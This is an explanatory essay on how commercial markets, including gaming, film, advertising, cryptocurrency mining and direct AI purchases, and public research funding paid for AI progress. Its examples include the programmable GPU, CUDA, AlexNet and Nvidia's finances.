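# Which commercial markets paid for AI progress, and what that predicts

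## What it means for a market to pay for AI progress

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Building it takes computing power, data and skilled researchers, all of which are expensive. For years, a good part of the money came from people buying other things, such as video games, cinema tickets and advertisements beside search results. Customers started buying AI itself later, and they now spend a great deal on it. Investors, governments and universities have also paid for its development.

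Sales figures can show where money came from, but not whether AI would have advanced without it or whether customer demand influenced what researchers built. These are three separate claims, and writers on the subject easily confuse them.

### Computing power, data and researchers

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. **Training** means finding useful values for the weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. **Inference** means running the trained network with its weights fixed, as when a user asks for a plan for a week in Lisbon and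 the network produces an itinerary.

A developer pays for a training run before it has anything to sell, and pays for inference whenever somebody uses the product. Models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer have made inference more expensive. AI firms often charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide compiled for Congress by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). With this pricing, both revenue and inference costs rise with use.

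Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. Much of that money goes on chips. A **graphics processing unit**, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed it to draw images, because the colour of each point on a screen can be calculated independently. Neural networks need similar arithmetic, with huge numbers of independent multiplications that an ordinary processor does far more slowly. The first and most compute-intensive stage of training a large model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or similar chips for weeks or months.

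Most of the data come from the internet. Developers gather a very large number of examples, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form a network can learn from. Later stages of training use smaller, more specialised datasets, and people have to write, label or grade many of the examples.

Researchers are the input that outsiders find hardest to count. They look for methods that get more out of the same chips and data, and the gains can be enormous. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI that speeds up the making of better AI, estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. The paper also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Most of the computing budget goes to research too. According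 to another estimate cited in the paper, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent only a tenth of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A market that paid for researchers may therefore have done as much for AI as one that paid for hardware, although hardware is much easier to find in a company's accounts.

### Four routes from a customer to AI

**Cross-subsidy** occurs when the customers of one product cover the cost of something built for other users. It is common with chips because designing one costs a great deal and making another copy costs comparatively little, so a company that sells millions of copies to one group can offer the same design cheaply to a much smaller group. In 2012 three researchers trained AlexNet, a network that cut image-recognition errors by an unprecedented margin, on two GTX 580 cards, which were originally made for gamers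 (Peddie, *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing*, 2026). Gamers had covered most of the cost of the design, and the researchers paid roughly what a gamer would.

A market can also pay for AI progress indirectly, by funding services that produce training data as a **by-product**. People who use an online service write text, upload pictures and click on some links rather than others, and all of this can later be used as training data. The market already pays for the service, including its servers and storage, for other reasons, so nobody needs to pay for the data itself. In 2012, for example, Google's research group Google Brain trained a large network on 10 million random images from YouTube videos, and the network learned to recognise cats although no one had labelled any.

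**Retained profit** is money that a company keeps after paying its costs and can spend on research its customers did not order. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about half of its $127.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from search and related advertising, based on figures in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* explains that the company books the development of its general AI models as a company-wide activity, outside the divisions that sell search and cloud computing. Advertisers have no say in that research, which Alphabet's managers chose to fund when they could have given the money to shareholders.

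Even at Alphabet, profit can fund only so much. The company's capital spending in the same quarter was $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash from its operations (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet also sold $12.4 billion of stock and borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes. Investors are now helping to fund spending that advertisers' money could once have covered alone.

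The remaining route is **direct purchase**, in which customers buy AI itself. For example, a retailer might pay by the token for a model to answer its customers' emails. Direct purchase has reversed the old cross-subsidy. Nvidia, which made the cards used to train AlexNet, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, of which $107.6 billion, or 93%, came from data centres. Gaming cards and all its other products made up the remaining 7%.

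Direct purchase also feeds on its own results, and a little arithmetic makes the mechanism clearer. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring an AI firm more revenue, the revenue buys more chips and data, and the chips and data make the next models better. They measure each link by its elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If the firm's investment grows in step with its revenue, the strength of the loop is:

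*(elasticity of revenue to capability) × (elasticity of capability to training compute + elasticity of capability to data)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% gain in capability raises revenue by 1.5%, that 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.2%, and that 1% more data raises it by 0.1%. The strength of the loop is then 1.5 × (0.2 + 0.1), or 0.45. If it were above 1, sales alone could keep progress accelerating. At 0.45, sales help, but acceleration would need another source, such as better algorithms.

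Gamers in 2012 bought graphics cards to play games, so a better image classifier did not lead them to buy more. Search is a mixed case. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits AI investment with driving the growth in search queries, so some of the research that advertising paid for now brings in advertising income.

If a search company buys GPUs with its advertising income, the chipmaker records a direct purchase, but the money is also profit that the search company retained from selling ads. Anyone adding up the contributions of different markets therefore has to decide how far back to trace each payment, or they will count the same dollar twice.

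Investors and public research funding also pay for AI progress, though neither is a product market in the sense used here. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing. It also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, which suggests that customers were covering most of its spending in those months. But investors' money also backs roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing. These investors are betting on customers the company doesn't have yet, so a market can affect research before it has paid for any.

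University research can proceed without even a prospective customer. Fei-Fei Li launched ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures used to train and test AlexNet, at Princeton in 2007, when much of her field preferred to make small improvements to algorithms. AlexNet depended on this university data as well as a games company's chips, so mentioning only the chips overstates the market's role.

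### Three meanings of "paid for"

The most modest claim is that a market **supplied the money**. Company accounts and sales records are often enough to settle whether it did, within the limits on tracing money just described.

A stronger claim is that the money **was necessary**, meaning that the advance would not have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as whether there were other buyers, another chip, another source of text or another employer. Necessity also comes in degrees. Without a given market, an advance might never have come, might have come five years late, or might have come on time at a slightly higher cost.

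The third claim is that the market **steered the direction** of the work, meaning that researchers built something different from what they would have built with the same money from another source. Supporting this claim requires evidence that customers' wants influenced the tasks researchers chose or the design of the machines.

A market can fund AI progress without making it happen sooner or influencing what gets built. In a hypothetical case, a search company spends $10 million of advertising profit on a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its researchers chose the problem years earlier at a university, and a charitable foundation had offered them the same sum on the same terms. Without the advertising money, the program would have appeared on the same day, and it contains nothing that advertisers wanted.

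Real cases such as AlexNet are less clear. It is easy to accept that gamers supplied much of the money behind the chip it used. Whether they were necessary depends on what the three researchers would have done with slower processors or a borrowed cluster of machines, which no one can test. Gamers may also have influenced the direction of research, although none of them asked for an image classifier. The cards they bought were good at programs made of many small, similar calculations, so researchers who had these cards had a reason to prefer methods that ran well on them. A market may steer a field in this way without any customer intending it or even knowing that the field exists.

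The route the money takes suggests how much customers will steer AI development. A customer who buys AI directly can stop paying when the product fails at the job, which gives the developer a strong reason to work on that job. When a company funds AI from retained profit, its managers choose what to work on, and they may follow the interests of the main business or their own curiosity. When AI progress is cross-subsidized or a by-product, the paying customers usually have something other than AI in mind. Particular cases can go against these presumptions.

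### Demand pull and technology push

The claims about necessity and direction rest on two general views of where inventions come from. **Demand pull** is the view that the size of the paying market determines how much invention happens and in what direction. On this view, if customers became willing to spend twice as much on automatic translation, researchers would do more work on it, some of it replacing research in fields with poorer customers.

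**Technology push** is the view that people invent what science and technique make possible, regardless of market demand. On this view, AI improves first at the tasks that suit its methods, and buyers find uses for it afterwards.

Few people need to reject either demand pull or technology push outright; *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026), a paper on how far commercial selection makes advances predictable, treats them as interacting influences. Demand pull requires that customers' money changed how much research happened or what it was about. Technology push can be true even if customers paid for everything, as long as someone else would have funded the same work. Even large revenues are therefore not enough to show which explanation is right.

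The relative strength of demand pull and technology push affects how to forecast which AI capabilities will advance next. If demand pull is strong, a list of what customers spend money on is a rough guide to what models will soon do better. If technology push is stronger, a forecaster would learn more from asking which tasks suit current training methods, and large markets could go years without a product that works.

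The other question is which AI safety work gets funded, and by whom. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that does not leak its clients' records, because a leak would hurt the bank. It has much less reason to pay for protection against external harms, which fall on people other than the seller and the buyer, such as the victims of a stranger who uses the same model to write malicious software. If customers' money directs safety research as it may direct work on capabilities, protection against external harms will depend on what companies choose to do with their profits, what the law requires of them, and what governments and donors fund.

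## Film effects and public research: where the programmable graphics chip came from

Two gaming cards could be used to train AlexNet in 2012 because programmers could make them calculate things other than pictures. Most graphics chips of the 1990s carried out a fixed list of drawing operations, and users could change the numbers but not the operations. The ideas that removed this limit came from film studios, university laboratories and a company that sold workstations to both. Several people worked in more than one of these places, so it is hard to separate what each place contributed.

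### The Geometry Engine

Much of the early work took place at the University of Utah. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave Utah $10 million for interactive graphics between 1968 and 1975, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing. Utah's students included Edwin Catmull, who later co-founded the film studio Pixar, and James Clark, who later taught at Stanford. At Stanford, again with DARPA's support, Clark designed a chip he named the Geometry Engine.

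A computer stores a three-dimensional object as a set of corner points. Whenever the object turns or the viewer moves, the computer must recalculate where each corner appears on the screen. Programmers write each point as four numbers and the movement as a 4 × 4 grid of numbers, or matrix. Multiplying the two gives the point's new position and takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions. In a 1980 description quoted by Electronic Design, Clark said the design used a single type of chip in 12 slightly different configurations. Together, these multiplied the matrices, cut away whatever fell outside the view and scaled the rest to fit the display.

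Neural networks also depend on matrix multiplication, but training one on the Geometry Engine would have been impractical. Clark's *The Geometry Engine* (1982) lists three basic operations for the chip, all of them steps in drawing.

Clark took the idea to Hewlett-Packard, DEC and other large computer makers, but none of them wanted it. Clark recalled in Computer Business Review that "they said that there was no demand". In 1982 he and a group of students founded Silicon Graphics to build workstations around the chip, and film studios became the company's most famous customers.

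### What a shader is

Once the computer has placed a surface on the screen, it still has to decide what colour each point should be. A **shader** is a small program that does this. For a matt surface lit by one lamp, the whole calculation can be as short as:

*colour = surface colour × lamp colour × max(0, N · L)*

N is the direction the surface faces and L is the direction of the lamp. The product N · L is 1 when the lamp is directly in front of the surface and falls to 0 when the light grazes it.

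Early graphics systems had a few built-in shading formulas, some of them invented at the University of Utah. Artists could change a surface's colour or move the light, but every surface still tended to look like the same plastic. Film-makers wanted skin, rust and wet leaves, and no fixed set of formulas could cover everything a director might ask for. In 1988 Pixar introduced RenderMan, rendering software that included a language for writing new shaders. Pat Hanrahan, then at Pixar, led the design. Pixar's *The Evolution of RenderMan* lists *The Abyss*, *Jurassic Park* and *Toy Story* among the films that used the software.

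A machine that can run any formula an artist writes can also run formulas unrelated to light. The multiplication that dims a red wall could also calculate the interest on a loan. Shaders also suit parallel hardware, because a chip can run the same shader on thousands of points at once.

RenderMan ran on ordinary processors, and artists often waited overnight for their frames, but a game has to draw each frame in a few hundredths of a second. In 2001 Nvidia began selling a graphics card, the GeForce 3, that could run very short shaders fast enough for games, but programmers had to write them in low-level code tied to the chip. Hanrahan had moved to Stanford by then, and his group there published a real-time shading language the same year. Its compiler, the program that translates readable code into machine instructions, split each shader into parts that ran once for each corner of a triangle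 and parts that ran for every pixel.

William Mark, a member of that group, then led the design of Cg ("C for graphics") at Nvidia, which released it in 2002. Cg let programmers write shaders for a mass-market chip in something close to an ordinary programming language. The idea had taken 14 years to move from Pixar, through a university, to Nvidia.

### Matrix multiplication disguised as drawing

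Researchers in other fields soon wanted to use these chips for cheap arithmetic. The chips still accepted only drawing commands, so scientists had to rewrite their calculations as shaders, according to Dally and Keckler's 2021 history of the GPU.

In 2001, Scott Larsen and David McAllister of the University of North Carolina published an early method for multiplying matrices on a graphics chip, before they had flexible shaders to work with. A programmer stored each matrix as a texture, a flat picture that the chip pastes onto surfaces, with one number in place of each pixel's colour. The programmer then told the chip to draw a square with one pixel for every number in the answer.

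Suppose the first matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The chip draws a square of four pixels twice. In the first drawing, it copies the first column of the first matrix across the square and the first row of the second matrix down it, then multiplies the two numbers at each pixel, treating them as colours. It does the same with the second column and the second row, and adds the new picture to the first, as it would add the light of a second lamp.

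| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drawing | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 3 × 6 = 18 |
| Second drawing | 2 × 7 = 14 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 4 × 7 = 28 | 4 × 8 = 32 |
| Final picture | 19 | 22 | 43 | 50 |

The final picture is the product of the two matrices. The method was awkward. Cards of that period stored each colour in only 256 steps, enough for a wall in a game but very coarse for physics, and the programmer had to fit every number into that range. Later cards handled fractions much more precisely, but the user still had to express the calculation as triangles and textures.

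The solution came from **stream processing**, a style of parallel computing that William Dally's group at Stanford had been developing. Fetching a number from memory can take far longer than multiplying it, so a stream processor is designed to do as much work as possible on each number while it is on the chip. The programmer arranges the data in long sequences called streams and writes small functions called kernels, which the machine applies to every element. A shader already fits this model because it is a small function applied to every pixel of a picture.

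Ian Buck, a doctoral student of Hanrahan's, was the main developer of Brook, a version of the C language with streams and kernels added. On a graphics card, Brook's compiler turned the kernels into shaders and the streams into textures. The computation still ran as graphics operations, but programmers no longer had to write it that way. Buck joined Nvidia in 2004 and helped turn the approach into CUDA, which Nvidia launched in 2006 and spread through its gaming cards. CUDA let programs use the chip's arithmetic units directly, without drawing commands.

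### How much the film studios bought

The film industry supplied the problem and the first widely used shading language, but it paid for a much smaller share of the hardware, as Silicon Graphics' sales show.

Silicon Graphics' first customers were largely engineers who wanted to test designs without building prototypes and chemists who wanted to look at molecules, according to *SGI*, a company history. Industrial Light & Magic, the effects house behind *Jurassic Park*, began using Silicon Graphics machines in 1987. *Virtual Actors*, part of a *Business Week* cover story, reported that by 1994 the company's chief executive, Edward McCracken, expected entertainment sales to double to $400 million in the 1995 financial year. Total revenue that year was $2.23 billion, according to Foremski, a technology journalist. If McCracken's forecast came true, entertainment made up about 18% of sales. Film's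 share would have been smaller, because entertainment also included television and other customers.

Individual orders suggest that film studios accounted for a small share of Silicon Graphics' sales. Industrial Light & Magic's production system, which Silicon Graphics described as the largest of its kind in entertainment, had more than 70 of the company's workstations in 1993. Ford had hundreds for styling cars and simulating crashes. *Fool Conference Call Synopsis* (Tidwell, 1997) reports that Pixar bought 60 Octane workstations in early 1997 for its next film. A Silicon Graphics announcement from the following year lists Octanes starting at $24,995, so Pixar's order was probably worth around $1.5 million, or less than 0.2% of the company's $909 million revenue in the quarter of the purchase. In the same quarter, America Online spent more than $25 million on servers, and Lockheed Martin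 ordered another $25 million worth for a postal contract.

Government was a bigger customer than any studio. According to Robinson in *Federal Focus Sharpens*, US federal buyers accounted for more than 20% of the company's $2.7 billion in sales in 2000, or about $540 million. That figure is only roughly comparable with the entertainment estimate, because it covers a different year and includes supercomputers and storage as well as graphics.

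Hollywood was a small customer for the company but a demanding one. In 1994 McCracken said, "That market is stretching the rubber band the furthest for us in technology." Two years later Computer Business Review described film production as the new testing ground for the company's machines and said the military's role in defining the leading edge had declined. McCracken, as chief executive, had good reason to talk up glamorous customers, but the magazine's account is consistent with his.

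This influence was mainly on a line of hardware that did not last. Silicon Graphics' *Form 8-K* (2003) announced a visualization system built around industry-standard graphics cards, with eight times the performance of the previous generation at a fifth of the price. By then the company's annual revenue had fallen to $962 million, from $3.66 billion in 1997. The studios did not make up for this by buying GPUs to render finished films, because for years the cards had too little memory for a feature film's scenes. Pixar says RenderMan began using ordinary processors and GPUs together in version 27, decades after the first release.

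The evidence that film steered the development of programmable graphics chips is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it paid for it. The shading languages that reached Nvidia's chips followed RenderMan's example, and Hanrahan worked on both RenderMan and later shading languages for graphics chips. It is less certain that film was necessary. Game developers also wanted surfaces that did not all look like plastic, and they would probably have asked for programmable chips eventually, perhaps with a clumsier language.

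### The case for public money

In *The Origins of GPU Computing* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2026), Dally and Hanrahan argue that more than 30 years of government-funded research produced the key ideas, from parallel computing and stream processing to real-time shading languages and programmable GPUs. Both took part in this research, so they know who did what, but they are also judging the importance of their own grants. Dally now works at Nvidia, which is less of a concern because the argument gives Nvidia less of the credit.

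The National Science Foundation's yearly spending on graphics rose from $93,000 to only $1.8 million between 1966 and 1985, while the National Research Council put the worldwide graphics market at $40 billion in 1997. Public money therefore paid for early research, but for very little of the hardware people eventually bought.

The stronger argument is that companies would not have done this research themselves. General Electric built a real-time colour flight simulator for NASA in 1967, but it sold its early image systems only to the government and never started its own virtual reality programme. The National Research Council found that industry seldom funds work it expects to take more than five to seven years to produce results. The big computer makers' rejection of Clark's Geometry Engine also fits this pattern, although DARPA had already paid for much of the risky work by then.

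McCracken wrote in *Computer Graphics* that without DARPA and the National Science Foundation the field would have developed "much more slowly", and perhaps not mainly in the United States. McCracken ran a company founded on that research, and the essay ends by appealing for more federal funding, but its claim about delay is fairly modest.

There is also evidence for the role of private research. Pixar developed RenderMan as a commercial product, though it used algorithms from universities. Wilson (1998) wrote in *Military simulation hits the wall* that the entertainment industry had been doing "the lion's share" of graphics and imaging research for several years. Companies could also reach some of the same ideas on their own. IBM began designing a simplified type of processor in the late 1970s, before DARPA-funded groups at Berkeley and Stanford started similar projects. But IBM never turned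 its machine into a product, and few people outside the company knew about it. The university groups published their work, and Silicon Graphics built its later workstations on the Stanford design.

Something similar probably holds for the programmable GPU. Nvidia had commercial reasons to make its chips more flexible, and scientists were already using them for matrix calculations by encoding the matrices as images. Someone would likely have built a general programming system for graphics cards without Brook, but it might have come years later, and a games company with no stream-processing research to borrow might have stopped at better shaders. Public money was therefore necessary in the weaker sense that the advance would otherwise have come later. The case is strongest for the early research and for training people such as Catmull, Clark and Buck. Public money also steered the work towards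 general computing, which neither film studios nor gamers had asked for.

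## Video games: how graphics card sales carried general-purpose computing

Film studios and public laboratories helped work out how a graphics chip could run any program, but they bought too few chips to make them cheap, whereas gamers bought millions. Because Nvidia put CUDA on every gaming card, gamers' purchases also put general-purpose parallel computers on the desks of people who had no plans to use them, including some in university laboratories.

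### Why games pay for parallel arithmetic

A high-definition screen has 1920 × 1080 pixels, or about 2 million. A game that redraws the screen 60 times a second must colour about 124 million pixels every second. If each colour takes 500 arithmetic operations (an invented number), the chip has to do 62 billion operations a second. Most pixels can be coloured independently, so chip designers can speed up the game by adding arithmetic units that run side by side.

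Gamers kept buying cards that could do more parallel arithmetic long after computers were fast enough for office work, because players could see the difference in their games. A faster card gives smoother motion and more realistic light, and a screen with twice as many pixels in each direction has four times as many to fill. Someone who mostly writes letters gains almost nothing from the same upgrade.

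The number of gamers matters because a chip's design cost is spread across all its buyers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip costs $300 million to design and $100 a copy to make. If 20,000 scientists are the only buyers, each must pay $15,000 towards the design, so the card costs $15,100 before profit. If 10 million gamers buy it too, each buyer's share of the design falls to about $30 and the card costs about $130 before profit. Each scientist saves nearly $15,000, a spillover from the demand for games.

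Engineers built special hardware for neural networks in the 1990s, but they had no mass market to spread the cost. In *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber contrasts those attempts with gaming cards and credits the "huge and competitive market" for video games with driving down hardware prices. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in a March 2026 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*) that a chip built for one narrow job can be excellent at it, but "the market size also dictates your R&D capacity".

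The same arithmetic makes it expensive to add a feature that gamers don't want. If general-purpose computing adds $10 to the cost of each card, putting it on 10 million cards costs $100 million, or $5,000 for each of the 20,000 scientists who will use it. A company thinking only of this year's customers would leave the feature off its gaming cards and sell it on an expensive professional model.

### CUDA on every card

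Nvidia sold professional cards under the name Tesla, but it also put CUDA on GeForce, its gaming brand, because Huang wanted a large installed base. Programmers want many people to be able to run their software, so they choose a system that is already on many machines, even if a rival is better designed. Huang's example was x86, the family of processors in most personal computers, which outlasted designs that engineers considered far more elegant.

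Nvidia was already selling millions of GeForce chips a year, so it could build an installed base for CUDA without persuading anyone to buy it. To attract programmers, the company then wrote books and taught classes at universities. According to Huang, many researchers there were gamers who built their own computers, and sometimes whole clusters, from PC parts.

Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2009), its annual report to US regulators, said that more than 25,000 developers were using CUDA and over 100 universities were teaching it by early 2009, a little over two years after the launch. Its examples of what CUDA could speed up included molecular simulation, medical imaging and the pricing of financial derivatives, but not neural networks. Three years later, Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2012 Form 10-K* (2012) reported that 35 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers had Tesla chips, up from 10 a year earlier.

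Gamers had not asked for CUDA, and Huang did not expect them to pay for it. They would pay only so much for a card, whatever it cost to make, so the extra cost came out of Nvidia's profit. Huang told the board that CUDA might one day earn better margins in workstations and supercomputers, which it did after about a decade. Gamers cross-subsidised researchers by covering the cost of the design both groups used, while Nvidia's shareholders gave up some profit to pay for the part only researchers wanted.

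### How much CUDA cost

Huang said that CUDA "completely consumed" Nvidia's gross profit. By his account, the company had a gross margin of 35%, and CUDA raised its costs by 50%. At that margin, a card that sells for $100 costs $65 to make and leaves $35 in gross profit. A 50% increase would raise the cost to $97.50 and reduce the gross profit to $2.50.

Nvidia's published results don't fit this account. In the table below, the figures for fiscal 2006 to 2008 come from the *FY2008 Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2008), for 2009 to 2011 from Nvidia (2011), and for 2012 from Nvidia (2012). Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2008 is mostly calendar 2007. Nvidia released CUDA during fiscal 2007.

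| Fiscal year | Revenue | Gross margin | Research spending | Research as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $2.38 billion | 38.3% | $357 million | 15% |
| 2007 | $3.07 billion | 42.4% | $554 million | 18% |
| 2008 | $4.10 billion | 45.6% | $692 million | 17% |
| 2009 | $3.42 billion | 34.3% | $856 million | 25% |
| 2010 | $3.33 billion | 35.4% | $909 million | 27% |
| 2011 | $3.54 billion | 39.8% | $849 million | 24% |
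| 2012 | $4.00 billion | 51.4% | $1,003 million | 25% |

Nvidia's gross margin rose in the year of the launch and again in the year after. The company made a net profit of $797.6 million in fiscal 2008. If its gross margin had really fallen to 2.5% that year, it would have had about $100 million of gross profit to cover more than $1 billion of operating expenses, and would have lost over $900 million. The GeForce 8 series, the first chips to support CUDA, generally had higher margins than earlier generations, according to the *FY2008 Annual Report on Form 10-K*.

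CUDA may have raised the cost of one chip by 50% at one time, but it can't have raised costs that much across the whole business. This is true even though Huang might have been comparing the cards with hypothetical ones without CUDA, which could have been more profitable still. Nvidia's costs in fiscal 2008 were 54.4% of revenue. If CUDA had increased all of them by half, they would otherwise have been about 36%, and the gross margin about 64%, well above anything Nvidia achieved in these seven years.

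The margin fell to about 35% in fiscal 2009, and Nvidia made a small loss, but there are explanations other than CUDA. The company set aside $196 million to repair or replace laptop chips with faulty packaging, which took about six percentage points off the margin. Unsold stock and price competition account for much of the rest. There was also a recession, and revenue in the final quarter was 60% lower than a year earlier, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA reports Q4 fiscal'09 financial results*. In the previous quarter, two years after CUDA's launch, the margin was still 41%, based on the *Q309 Form 10-Q* (2008). The larger loss in fiscal 2010 included $94 million more for the faulty chips and a $140.2 million charge for buying back employees' stock options.

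Huang also remembered the company's market value falling from perhaps $6–8 billion to about $1.5 billion after the launch. The shares actually rose 19% in the year to January 2008, then fell 69% over the next year, when an index of semiconductor companies fell 40%. At $7.21, the lowest price between late January and April 2009, Nvidia's 542 million shares were still worth $3.9 billion. The company also had enough money when it took on the cost of CUDA to spend $976 million buying back its own shares over fiscal 2008 and 2009.

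Some of CUDA's cost probably appears in the research budget, because gross margin leaves out the salaries of the engineers who wrote its software. Research spending nearly tripled in six years and rose from 15% to 25% of revenue. Nvidia did not report CUDA's share, and the total also reflects mobile phone chips, acquisitions and a change in how companies account for stock options, so the cost of CUDA remains unknown. Huang remembered it as a threat to the company, but it did not wipe out Nvidia's profits.

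Nvidia kept funding research through the downturn. In fiscal 2010, with sales still 19% below their peak, it spent $818 million on research, excluding the one-off charge for stock options. It had enough cash to do this because of the profits it had made in the good years, many of them from games.

### Neural networks on gaming cards

By 2005, before CUDA existed, a few researchers had trained neural networks on graphics chips by writing the calculations as drawing operations. The gains were modest, and the programs were hard to write and debug.

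In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford used CUDA to train deep belief networks on a GeForce GTX 280. Nvidia had promoted this card as having 50% more gaming performance than an earlier model. Deep belief networks learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Each adjustment to the weights depends on the one before, so the training is hard to divide among several computers. But the multiplications within a single adjustment are independent, which suits a graphics card.

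Moving data on and off the card was the main obstacle. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that time was spent on arithmetic. The researchers therefore kept the network's weights in the card's memory throughout training and sent over the examples in large batches.

They timed the card against a dual-core processor running well-optimised software, using a million examples per test. A network with about 600,000 weights took 497 seconds on the processor and 39 seconds on the card, 12.9 times faster. For a network with 45 million weights, the time fell from nearly 35 hours to 29 minutes, a 72.6-fold gain. Bigger networks gained more because their larger matrices used more of the card's capacity. Networks with sparser connections ran only about ten times faster.

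This made much larger experiments practical. The deep belief networks that Raina and colleagues found in earlier papers had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights. They estimated that the card could train one with 100 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks. DARPA and the US Navy's research office funded the work. Raina and colleagues thanked three people for helping to assemble the hardware, which fits Huang's description of researchers building their own machines.

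A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used the same model of card to test whether an old method had been held back by a lack of computing power. They worked with MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Other groups had been reducing errors on it with increasingly elaborate techniques. Cireşan's team took a plain network with many layers, trained it in the usual way by passing errors backwards through the layers, and slightly distorted the training images on every pass so that the network rarely saw the same picture twice.

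The card did the main training calculations 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. The best network, with 12 million weights, trained for 114.5 hours. At one-fortieth of the speed, the same run would have taken about six months. The network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, compared with the previous record of 0.39%. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. In a follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), the group reported that newer cards were more than 50 times faster than an ordinary processor.

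AlexNet's improvement was much harder to overlook than the one on MNIST, which came to four digits in every 10,000. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained the network, which had 60 million weights, on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet. Each of their two GTX 580 cards had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network and its training calculations, so they put half of the network's units on each card and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days. Their winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet competition combined several such networks. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

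The standard GTX 580 went on sale in late 2010 for $499, and versions with 3 gigabytes of memory cost somewhat more. For little more than $1,000, the Toronto group got two cards designed by Nvidia, which was spending around $850 million a year on research. Nvidia told investors that chips of this generation excelled at tessellation, which divides surfaces in a game into finer triangles.

### What would have happened without the gamers

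Gamers supplied most of the money for these cards, although Nvidia's GeForce sales also included laptops whose owners never played demanding games. It is less clear whether the cards were necessary. Google's cat-recognising network, also from 2012, ran on about 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 1,000 machines. A rich company could therefore train a large network without graphics cards, but a university group usually couldn't.

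Without gaming cards, deep learning's breakthrough would probably have come a few years later, from a company with its own data centre. Nvidia may have been easier to replace than the gamers who bought its cards. Its main rival, ATI, was also opening its graphics chips to general-purpose programs, but ATI depended on gamers too.

Gaming cards also influenced the direction of research. Games need fast arithmetic with moderate precision, which suits neural networks better than many scientific simulations. AlexNet had to be split in two because a gaming card had limited memory. This is a small example of what some researchers call the hardware lottery, in which a method succeeds partly because it suits the available machines. Nvidia had opened its chips to general programs before most of the demand existed, and neural network researchers then found a use for them that Nvidia had not been advertising.

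### Cryptocurrency miners

Cryptocurrency miners, like researchers, wanted the cards for work other than graphics. To mine a currency such as Ethereum, a computer combined recent transactions with a trial number and ran them through a scrambling formula. If the result fell below a set threshold, the miner earned new coins; otherwise, the computer tried another number. Each guess was independent of the others, so a chip built to process pixels independently was also good at mining.

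Cryptocurrency mining brought in a lot of money, but unpredictably. Nvidia attributed $289 million of revenue in the quarter to April 2018 to products sold specifically for mining. That fell to $18 million in the next quarter, and the company told investors to expect nothing further. Many miners had also bought ordinary GeForce cards, which Nvidia counted as gaming sales. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the company $5.5 million for failing to disclose how much mining had contributed to the growth of its gaming business in fiscal 2018.

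Cryptocurrency miners also bought gaming cards, so Nvidia's gaming revenue is an unreliable measure of what gamers paid, particularly in 2017 and 2021. Miners' money helped fund the same chip designs that AI researchers used, but there is little sign that mining changed those designs much. In 2021, Nvidia tried to separate gamers from miners by slowing mining on some new GeForce cards and selling different cards to miners. Most of the mining demand disappeared after Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

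### Data centres overtake gaming

Nvidia's data centre revenue first exceeded its gaming revenue in the quarter to July 2020, at $1.75 billion compared with $1.65 billion. Part of the growth in data centre revenue came from Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment that Nvidia had just bought. Gaming revenue soon became larger again, helped by the pandemic and another cryptocurrency mining boom.

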